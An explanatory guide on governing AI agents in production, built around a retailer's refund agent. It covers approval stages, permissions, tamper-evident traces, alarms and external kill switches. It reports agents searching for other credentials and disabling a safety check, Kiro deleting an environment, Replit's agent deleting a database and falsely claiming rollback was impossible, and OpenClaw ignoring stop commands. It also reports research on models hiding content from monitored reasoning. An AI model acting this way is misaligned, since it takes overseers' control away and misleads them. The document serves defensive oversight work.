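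If the results are good enough, the retailer lets the agent act within limits, such as the $100 limit in the table. Eventually the retailer may let the agent act alone on everything the hard limits permit, with employees auditing a sample afterwards. Auditing 50 random decisions costs $60 a day, compared with $2,400 for reviewing every decision. The audit finds errors too late to prevent them, but it can reveal a new fault. If the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, the auditors would find about five errors a day instead of one.

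Gift-card orders can stay at the proposal stage while simple returns move on to later stages. The retailer should set the maximum error rate for each stage in advance. After a change of model or policy, it should move the agent back a stage until the agent has passed the tests again.

Claude Code's users seem to make a similar transition without a formal plan. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Monitoring works well for code, which a programmer can test before release, but a refund may reach the customer's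 account before anyone interrupts the agent.

### Agents that check other agents

Since people tire, a company may be tempted to have several agents check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't meet both goals, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed.

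A team of AI agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, generally built less safe software than a single agent. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team behaves on another task.

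The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to fix it because it was outside their assigned part. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

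The study covered only Claude models, and only on tasks that forced a conflict between safety and business goals. Still, if a retailer handles refunds with one agent that reads messages, another that applies the policy and a third that pays, it should make one of them responsible for the whole refund.

Unlike a team of colleagues, Anthropic's automated check has only one job, which is to decide whether an action may go ahead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. An AI reviewer for refunds should be independent in the same way.

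### Enforcing the decision with permissions

Written instructions don't reliably enforce any of these limits, so the limits have to be in software that the agent can't change. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic reports that one of its agents ran into a login error and searched for other credentials, the keys and passwords that give software access to a system. Another retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off.

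The first measure is to give the agent narrow credentials. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to add payees or edit the policy. Broader credentials shouldn't be stored anywhere it can find them. Exceptions to the approval requirement should be just as narrow. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had given standing approval to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

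Test and live systems should have separate credentials, so an agent that confuses the two can't damage live data. Anthropic's list of internal incidents includes one in which an agent tried to restructure a live database.

Caps on spending and on the number of actions limit the damage from faults that multiply payments. The refund agent handles about 83 requests an hour, so a cap of 120 refunds an hour would leave room for busy periods and still stop a loop that paid customers repeatedly. The cap wouldn't stop wrong refunds caused by the mistaken 300-day return policy, because the agent would make them at a normal pace. The payment system could prevent those by holding any refund more than 30 days after delivery for an employee's approval, using a date limit stored separately from the policy file.

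For rare changes with wide effects, the retailer can require two people to approve. A second employee might well have noticed that the new policy file was a draft. This adds little work when there are only a few such changes a month, and people are less likely to approve a request without reading it if they seldom see one.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. It affected one region, in mainland China. On 19 February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI agent had caused the interruption.

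According to GeekWire's detailed summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Several employees said this was the second disruption involving AI tools in recent months. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

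Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions) had the wrong settings, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the interruption as brief, said it had received no customer inquiries about it, and called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

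Both sides agree that the interruption happened and affected one service in one region. They disagree about its cause and about the second event. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without endorsing either.

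The accounts are compatible on the main point, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. The *Financial Times* relied on anonymous sources, while Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in blaming the permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But an engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live environment as a routine fix, so a role that had caused no trouble when engineers used it could still have been too broad for an agent.

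Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access in general, not only for AI tools. After later outages of its retail website, which were unrelated to the AWS incident, Amazon denied having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It said only one of those outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

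Amazon didn't specify whether a colleague now reviews each change to a production system or only the decision to give someone access. If colleagues review only access, an agent using an approved engineer's role could still delete an environment before anyone else saw the command.

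## Recording what the system does

Outsiders can't tell whether Kiro deleted the AWS environment, because Amazon hasn't published a record of the agent's actions. A company that keeps no record of its own agent's actions has the same problem when the agent goes wrong. In Sinch's survey, 16% of the companies that had withdrawn an agent couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

The retailer needs records to notice a fault, find its cause, identify every customer affected, and prove what happened if someone disputes it. A chart of hourly refunds may show that something changed when an employee uploaded the draft policy, but it can't show which file the agent read. A trace, the time-ordered record of one task, can. To find the other affected customers, staff must be able to search all the traces for that file. A trace is weak evidence for a bank or a court if the agent or an engineer could have edited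 it.

### The trace of a wrong refund

Suppose the draft policy with the 300-day return period is live, and the payment system holds any refund more than 30 days after delivery until an employee approves it. On 12 May, a customer asks to return a kettle. A complete trace might look like this:

| Time | Step | Details in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Task begins | Request 4817 and the customer's message; refund agent version 12; instructions version 31 |
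| 10:02:12 | Agent looks up the order | Order 77120; credential: refund agent, read-only; result: kettle, $60, delivered 7 February |
| 10:02:13 | Agent reads the policy | Returns policy version 9; result: customers have 300 days |
| 10:02:15 | Model replies | Model requested; exact model that replied; output: refund $60 |
| 10:02:16 | Payment system holds the refund | Rule: more than 30 days since delivery |
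| 10:09:40 | Employee approves | Employee 212; the screen showed the delivery date and the 300-day clause |
| 10:09:41 | Agent sends the refund | Order 77120, $60, original card; credential: refund agent, payments; result: paid, payment number 90331 |
| 10:09:43 | Agent emails the customer | Full text of the email; result: sent |

The customer returned the kettle after 94 days, so the refund was wrong. The fault was in version 9 of the policy. The agent applied the policy it received, and the employee saw a clause that supported the decision. Without the version number, an investigator could easily blame the model or employee 212. The retailer also has to keep every old version of the policy and the instructions, or the recorded version numbers will refer to files that no longer exist.

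If the draft was live for a day, a program can search that day's 2,000 traces for refunds that relied on version 9 and came more than 30 days after delivery. Without traces, staff might have to recheck all 2,000 requests, which would take 100 hours. Reversing the mistaken refunds also requires other records, such as the payment numbers.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The retailer's model, agent software and payment system may come from three suppliers, each with its own name for the same detail. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, publishes shared names for these details. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call. The spans from one task form a trace.

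OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and the data source. It also has separate fields for the model the company requested and the model that replied. In its examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets a reply from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version of that model. A company that records only the model it requested might not notice when its supplier changes the version that replies.

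Several details in the kettle's trace are optional or missing from the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name, but its arguments and results are recorded only if a company switches this on. With the default settings, the trace would show that the agent called the refund tool, but not that it paid $60 or for which order. Neither document lists a field for the credential or the approver, so the retailer would have to add its own.

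The conventions are also unfinished. In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the old page is no longer maintained. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still listed them as "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive versions, including a new name for the field for the model's supplier.

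A renamed field can disable an alarm without any error message, because a search for the old name finds nothing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) warns of such silent failures. The retailer can still use the conventions, which make it easier to change monitoring software later. But it should choose one version, and after every upgrade run a test refund to check that each field arrives.

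### A separate identity for each agent

If the refund agent uses a manager's login, the records won't show which of them issued a refund, so each agent needs its own identity and credentials. The record should also show who gave the agent the task.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that existing permission systems handle chains of instructions badly. When a person instructs one agent and that agent instructs another, the software typically checks only the most recent caller. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain and allowing an action only if every person and agent in it has the authority for that action.

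The rule would have helped in the Australian Signals Directorate's example, in which someone outside the privileged IT group asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs. The agent had permission to delete them, but the person presumably didn't, so the software would have blocked the deletion. Tallam has tested the core software but not the full system with a live agent, and argues for its guarantees but doesn't formally prove them. Recording who made each request is the simpler part of the design, and a company can adopt it without the rest.

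An agent is harder to identify when it acts on other companies' websites. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents in their index publish stable identifiers that websites can use to recognise them, and six present themselves as ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If customers start sending agents to ask for refunds, the retailer often won't know whether a request came from a person.

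### Logs the agent can't alter

The firewall example also shows how an agent can destroy evidence without intending to hide anything. The payment system and the software around the agent should write the refund logs, not the agent. They should send each entry to storage that accepts new entries but rejects changes and deletions, and the agent's credentials shouldn't give access to that storage. The same limits should apply to the engineers who maintain the agent, since an investigation may concern their mistakes.

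Tallam also wants logs to be tamper-evident, so that an investigator can detect a change. In one common method, software computes a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. If someone edits an old entry, its code changes, and the code stored with the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the company should regularly copy the latest code to a system that this person can't access.

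### How much to keep

Customers' messages may contain addresses, health details or card numbers, and a complete copy in the logs could also leak. For this reason, and because of storage costs, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. A company can choose to include them directly in the trace, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for testing. For live systems that handle sensitive data or large amounts of data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers can then investigate a slow payment system without reading anyone's messages.

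Storing the refund agent's traces costs little. If a full trace takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 requests a day produce about 73 gigabytes a year, which costs a few dollars a month in ordinary cloud storage. Monitoring services often charge much more, and a coding agent that reads thousands of files produces far larger traces. Companies facing these higher costs often keep only a random sample. A 10% sample would be enough to estimate how often the payment system is slow, but the retailer would lose the traces of nine in ten customers with a wrong refund. It should keep every trace in which the agent took an action.

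Disputes can also last a long time. The tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's case in 2024, more than a year after Air Canada's chatbot gave the answer. The retailer might delete most messages after a few months but keep the decisions, amounts, policy versions and approvals for as long as a customer could bring a claim. It should keep the full content of any disputed case until the dispute ends. Some laws also set minimum periods for keeping logs.

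### Which signals should raise an alarm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, names three things that monitoring can detect in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026): mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. An agent that split a $150 refund into two payments to stay under the $100 approval limit would be following an unsanctioned strategy. For the refund agent, useful signals include:

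| Signal | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More refunds than usual on orders delivered over 30 days ago | Wrong policy file or misread dates |
| Two payments on one order | A lost reply from the payment system, or a split refund |
| A payment with no matching trace | Someone, or the agent, used the credential outside the normal route |
| An attempt at an action that software blocks | Unclear instructions, or a customer's message that manipulates the agent |
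| A new model, policy or instruction version | A change that nobody has tested |
| A sudden rise in refusals | Wrong refusals, which refund totals alone would hide |

Staff should investigate even a single payment that has no trace. For signals that vary in normal use, the retailer has to choose a threshold. Suppose employees approve an average of two late refunds an hour as exceptions. An alarm set to go off at six approvals in an hour will be triggered by chance alone about every two and a half days. If it is set at eight, chance will trigger it about every five weeks.

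If the draft policy raised the rate to 20 an hour, the count would reach six after 18 minutes and eight after 24. The higher threshold would let through about two more wrong refunds, which would cost $300 at the average of $150 each, including the follow-up. It would also spare the staff about 11 false alarms a month. People who receive a false alarm every few days may well stop reading the alarms.

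No alarm of this kind would find 20 wrong refunds scattered across a day, so the retailer still needs the daily audit of random cases.

### The Replit incident and the agent's own account

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing in the production system was supposed to change.

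When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that the rollback function, which restores earlier data, wouldn't work in this case. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Lemkin complained on social media that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and that one database contained about 4,000 people who didn't exist.

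Most of the public details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent's confession was no better as evidence than its claim about recovery. A model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. After an angry question about a missing database, an apology that mentions panic fits well, whether or not anything like panic played a part. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about rollback or not known what recovery options existed, and in either case its answers would be unreliable. The database's command log could show what the agent had deleted, and trying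 to restore a copy could show whether recovery was possible.

An agent's account can be wrong even if it accurately reports everything the agent received. In Wednesday's double refund, the agent received only one confirmation. If a supervisor asked how much it had refunded, "$60" would be a reasonable answer, but the payment system's records would show $120. Staff can ask the agent where to start looking, then check the answer against records the agent didn't write.

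### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company that stores this text might treat it as a record of why the agent acted. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some support for doing so. If a model can't easily control what it writes while reasoning, the text is more likely to reveal a problem.

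AISI has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

One of these properties is that models need to write steps down at all. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still struggled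 to keep this up over very long texts.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training and design affect the same two abilities. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could also do more without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the model's control over what it writes. The researchers conclude that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers build more intelligent systems, though they call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

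These tests show what models can do, but they don't measure how often a business agent's reasoning omits something important. AISI's result on omitting content comes from models that were explicitly told to omit it, and AISI has no figures for ordinary use. So written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. If it puts a delivery 20 days ago and the order record shows 94 days, an investigator has probably found the mistake. But flawless reasoning doesn't prove that the refund was right, or that the text includes everything that influenced the decision.

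### What vendors disclose

A company that buys an agent can record only the activity that the product makes visible, and vendors publish little about what that includes. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 widely used general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. They used only public sources and did not test the products. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

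The index lists 25 agents with no published results from internal safety tests and 23 with no information about third-party testing. Only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex had documented third-party tests. An outside firm had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning but not detailed tool calls, which would be more useful to an investigator. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual tasks.

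Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A retailer with such a platform might have to shut down its delivery-tracking agent to stop a faulty refund agent.

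Vendors may have features they haven't documented, or may have added some since the end of 2025, so the index is most useful as a list of things to ask about.

| Question for the vendor | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How often did the complete agent fail your own tests, and how? | Results for the version on sale, not only for the model inside it |
| Who outside your company has tested it? | The tester's full report, including the method |
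| Can we export every tool call with its arguments, result, credential and approver? | The exported trace of a task that the buyer chooses |
| Who can change or delete the logs, and how long do you keep them? | The access settings and a contract term |
| Which alarms can we set ourselves? | An alarm that goes off during the demonstration |
| Can we stop one agent, or one task, without stopping the others? | A demonstration while several tasks are running |
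| Will you tell us before you change the model or its instructions? | A contract term, and the exact model name in every trace |

Before it signs a contract, the retailer can have the vendor process 20 test refunds, some under a wrong policy file, and hand over the traces. Using only the traces, an employee who didn't watch the test should be able to work out which file caused the errors and which test customers the errors affected. If the traces lack these details, the retailer may be able to record them in its own order and payment systems, which receive the agent's requests.

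## Designing the stop

When an alarm shows that the refund agent is making mistakes, the retailer has to halt one refund, the whole agent or something in between. Wrong payments continue if the stop is too narrow, but a stop that is too wide makes every customer wait and may interrupt some payments halfway. The retailer should build its stops and decide who may use them in advance, because a fast fault leaves no time to do this.

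### From pausing one task to shutting down the service

A company can stop an agent in at least five ways, from narrow to wide, and each can leave something running.

| Stop | What it halts | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Work on one customer's request | Every other request, including those with the same fault |
| Refuse new work | Requests that arrive from now on | Requests the agent has already started, and jobs already in its queue |
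| Disable one tool | Refund payments, for example | The rest of the agent, which may go on emailing customers about refunds it can't pay |
| Revoke credentials | Everything the agent does with those credentials | Payments that the bank has already accepted, and sub-agents with credentials of their own |
| Shut down the service | The agent's own software | Jobs that other systems have already received, such as payments due to go out tonight |

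A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. If the refund agent has handed a batch of emails to a sub-agent on another server, shutting down the refund agent may not stop the emails, so the software around the agent has to keep a list of its sub-agents and stop them too.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. Many systems check a password once and then issue a temporary pass, which might be valid for an hour. Cancelling the password prevents the agent from getting a new pass but doesn't cancel the old one. The payment system should check before every payment that the agent still has permission. In Tallam's tests, software made decisions of this kind in under ten millionths of a second. Checking over a network takes longer, but customers wouldn't notice the delay.

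Tallam also describes milder interruptions that deal with a single action. Software could reduce a $90 refund to the $60 the customer paid, or defer a refund until the returned kettle reaches the warehouse. It could also narrow the agent's permissions for the rest of the task. With these options, the retailer doesn't have to choose between letting a doubtful refund through and stopping the agent.

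A complete shutdown can cause errors. Suppose a customer agrees to keep a scratched $60 kettle in return for $20. An engineer shuts the agent down after it sends the payment but before it marks the request as finished. When the agent restarts, it finds the request still open and may pay another $20. The limit on total refunds wouldn't block this, because $40 is less than the customer paid.

### Cutting the power or stopping in a safe state

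Factory machines present the same problem. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The refund agent could have an equivalent of each category.

| Category | Machine | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the software and revoke its credentials at once |
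| 1 | Brake under power, then cut the power | Refuse new requests, settle the payments in progress, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Brake, but leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials in place |

A heavy flywheel can keep spinning dangerously for a long time after its power is cut, so it is better to brake it before cutting the power. Control Design also warns that an emergency stop shouldn't create new hazards, such as upsetting a load.

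Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 doesn't qualify because the machine still has power and could restart without any further step. However, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, notes that a robot can resume work sooner if its power stays on.

A category 1 stop will usually be best for the refund agent. The payment system could reject new refunds immediately, give the agent's software 30 seconds to record which payments went through, and then revoke all its credentials. A category 0 stop suits an agent that is deleting a live database, because the agent destroys more data every second it runs and has no work worth finishing. Category 2 is good enough for routine maintenance.

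After an emergency stop, a machine must not restart until somebody resets it by hand. Company servers, however, often restart any program that stops, in case it has crashed, so an engineer who kills only the agent's program may find it running again seconds later. The stop should therefore change a setting outside the agent that the server checks before starting the agent, and only a person should be able to change that setting back.

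### Waymo's partial stop

In November 2026, Waymo suspended all its driverless taxi rides on freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

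Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the pause outside California was voluntary, although the headline suggests otherwise. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The retailer could make a similar partial stop by sending gift-card orders to employees while the agent handles everything else. This works only if the fault is confined to gift-card orders. City streets have construction zones too, so Waymo's choice makes sense if the fault is specific to freeways or does much less harm at lower speeds.

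Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the pause came six days after the first incident, and the department said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Technopolis News reports the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. A company that resumes work after a partial stop needs evidence that its repair worked.

### Why the switch has to be outside the model

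An employee who tells an agent to stop is making a request, and the agent may not comply. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, is the researcher in Yan's example. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to, but it deleted emails from her inbox.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to delete emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which Yue told the agent it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes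 on that computer. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

Yue said the problem was that her inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw shortened the conversation and lost her original instruction. That could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why three later messages failed to stop it. The software may have held the messages back until the agent finished its current commands, or the model may have received them and carried on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) links to a single news report of Yue's account, which doesn't show which of these happened.

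Killing the processes worked whatever the cause, because it didn't depend on the model reading anything. The retailer's equivalent is to have the payment system reject the agent's refunds. Hemingway (2026) similarly recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the switch.

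The switch should work even when part of the control system breaks down. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it, which engineers call failing closed. If the payment system couldn't reach the server that stores the agent's permissions, it would pay nothing. This would delay honest customers' refunds, but otherwise nobody could stop the agent during the outage.

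Developers can also make models more likely to obey a stop command. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model that almost always obeys needs an external switch in case it disobeys a stop command or never receives it.

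### How fast the damage grows

The time to stop runs from the first faulty action to the last. It includes detecting the fault, deciding to stop and carrying out the stop. The damage is roughly:

damage = faulty actions per minute × minutes to stop × cost of each faulty action

Suppose an error in a policy file makes the agent issue a wrong refund for every request. The alarm goes off after 20 minutes. The employee on duty spends 25 minutes looking for a manager to approve a stop, and an engineer takes five minutes to disable refunds. In those 50 minutes, the agent makes about 69 wrong refunds, which cost $10,400. An instant switch would save about $1,000 of this, while letting the employee stop the agent without approval would save about $5,200.

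A fault can also make the agent act much faster than customers write. If it got into a loop and sent ten refunds a second, it would make 30,000 in 50 minutes. The cap of 120 refunds an hour changes the result completely:

| Fault | Stopped after 5 minutes | Stopped after 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every request refunded wrongly, at the normal pace | 7 wrong refunds, $1,000 | 69 wrong refunds, $10,400 |
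| Ten wrong refunds a second, no cap | 3,000 wrong refunds, $450,000 | 30,000 wrong refunds, $4.5 million |
| Ten wrong refunds a second, with the cap | At most 120 wrong refunds, $18,000 | At most 120 wrong refunds, $18,000 |

At ten refunds a second, the agent reaches its cap of 120 an hour within 12 seconds and then has to wait. The company still needs the stop, because 120 wrong refunds an hour would cost $432,000 a day if nobody intervened.

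The formula assumes that every faulty action costs the same. It is less accurate when actions affect one another, as when a trading system's own orders move the price at which it has to trade.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its trading software. The software was not an AI model, but the failure to stop it is relevant to any system that acts quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

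Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, they activated the old function instead of the new code.

The old function originally stopped once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't retest the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

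Knight had a chance to detect the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Soon after the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits either, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. If these positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within about a second. An automatic stop at that limit could have prevented almost all of the loss.

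Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the software went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old function too, which made the problem worse. Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers without knowing the cause and looked for it afterwards.

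Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It also knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one trading group already had them for some of its strategies. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

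### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

An automatic cut-off halts a system when a measured quantity passes a limit. The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires something similar, though it doesn't use the term "kill switch". The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must control the financial limits itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate signed by Knight's chief executive insufficient because it mentioned only "processes" to comply.

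The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must also raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

The retailer has to choose what its cut-off measures. A limit on the number of refunds is simple, but a sale could double the number of requests and stop the agent when nothing is wrong. Comparing what comes in with what goes out is often better, and the SEC found that Knight's software lacked this check. Since one request rarely needs more than one payment, the retailer could stop the agent when five requests in an hour have each received two payments. A busy day would be unlikely to trigger this rule. It wouldn't catch the 300-day return policy,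 so the alarm on late refunds should also be able to stop the agent.

A false alarm costs the retailer little. If a cut-off halts the agent for half an hour, about 42 requests have to wait. Staff could decide them by hand in about two hours, for $50. In the worst case, where every request ends in a wrong refund, stopping the agent half an hour sooner saves about $6,250. The cut-off would therefore pay for itself even if only one stop in 100 were justified.

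Other systems can't tolerate so many false alarms. A driverless car that stops suddenly on a freeway endangers the people behind it, and a trading firm that halts halfway through a set of trades may be left with a risky position. Even in a refund department, staff may disable a cut-off that keeps interrupting their work.

One solution is to use two limits. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, distinguishes "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, from "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee reviews it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends that employees follow written steps and record why they released an order, and that a supervisor check their reasons separately. The retailer could add a soft limit of 100 refunds an hour, above which each refund waits for an employee to review it, and keep 120 as the hard limit.

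FINRA has also found brokers whose limits made no sense for their business, and brokers that let a trading venue set their limits. Some had inadequate rules for changing a limit during the day. If the retailer raises its cap to 300 refunds an hour for a sale, an employee should approve the change and the software should restore the old cap when the sale ends. Otherwise, the higher cap may still be in place months later.

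### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

The same European regulation requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, since it couldn't otherwise cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of building a single button for all its systems, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The retailer could apply the same test. If it runs three agents from different vendors, each may need its own switch, but the employee on duty should have to make only one decision to stop any or all of them.

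That employee should be able to stop the agent without a manager's approval. A mistaken half-hour stop costs about $50, while 25 minutes spent looking for a manager could cost $5,200. The retailer also has to promise not to punish employees for reasonable false alarms, or they will look for a manager anyway. Employees should sign in under their own names so the records show who used the switch.

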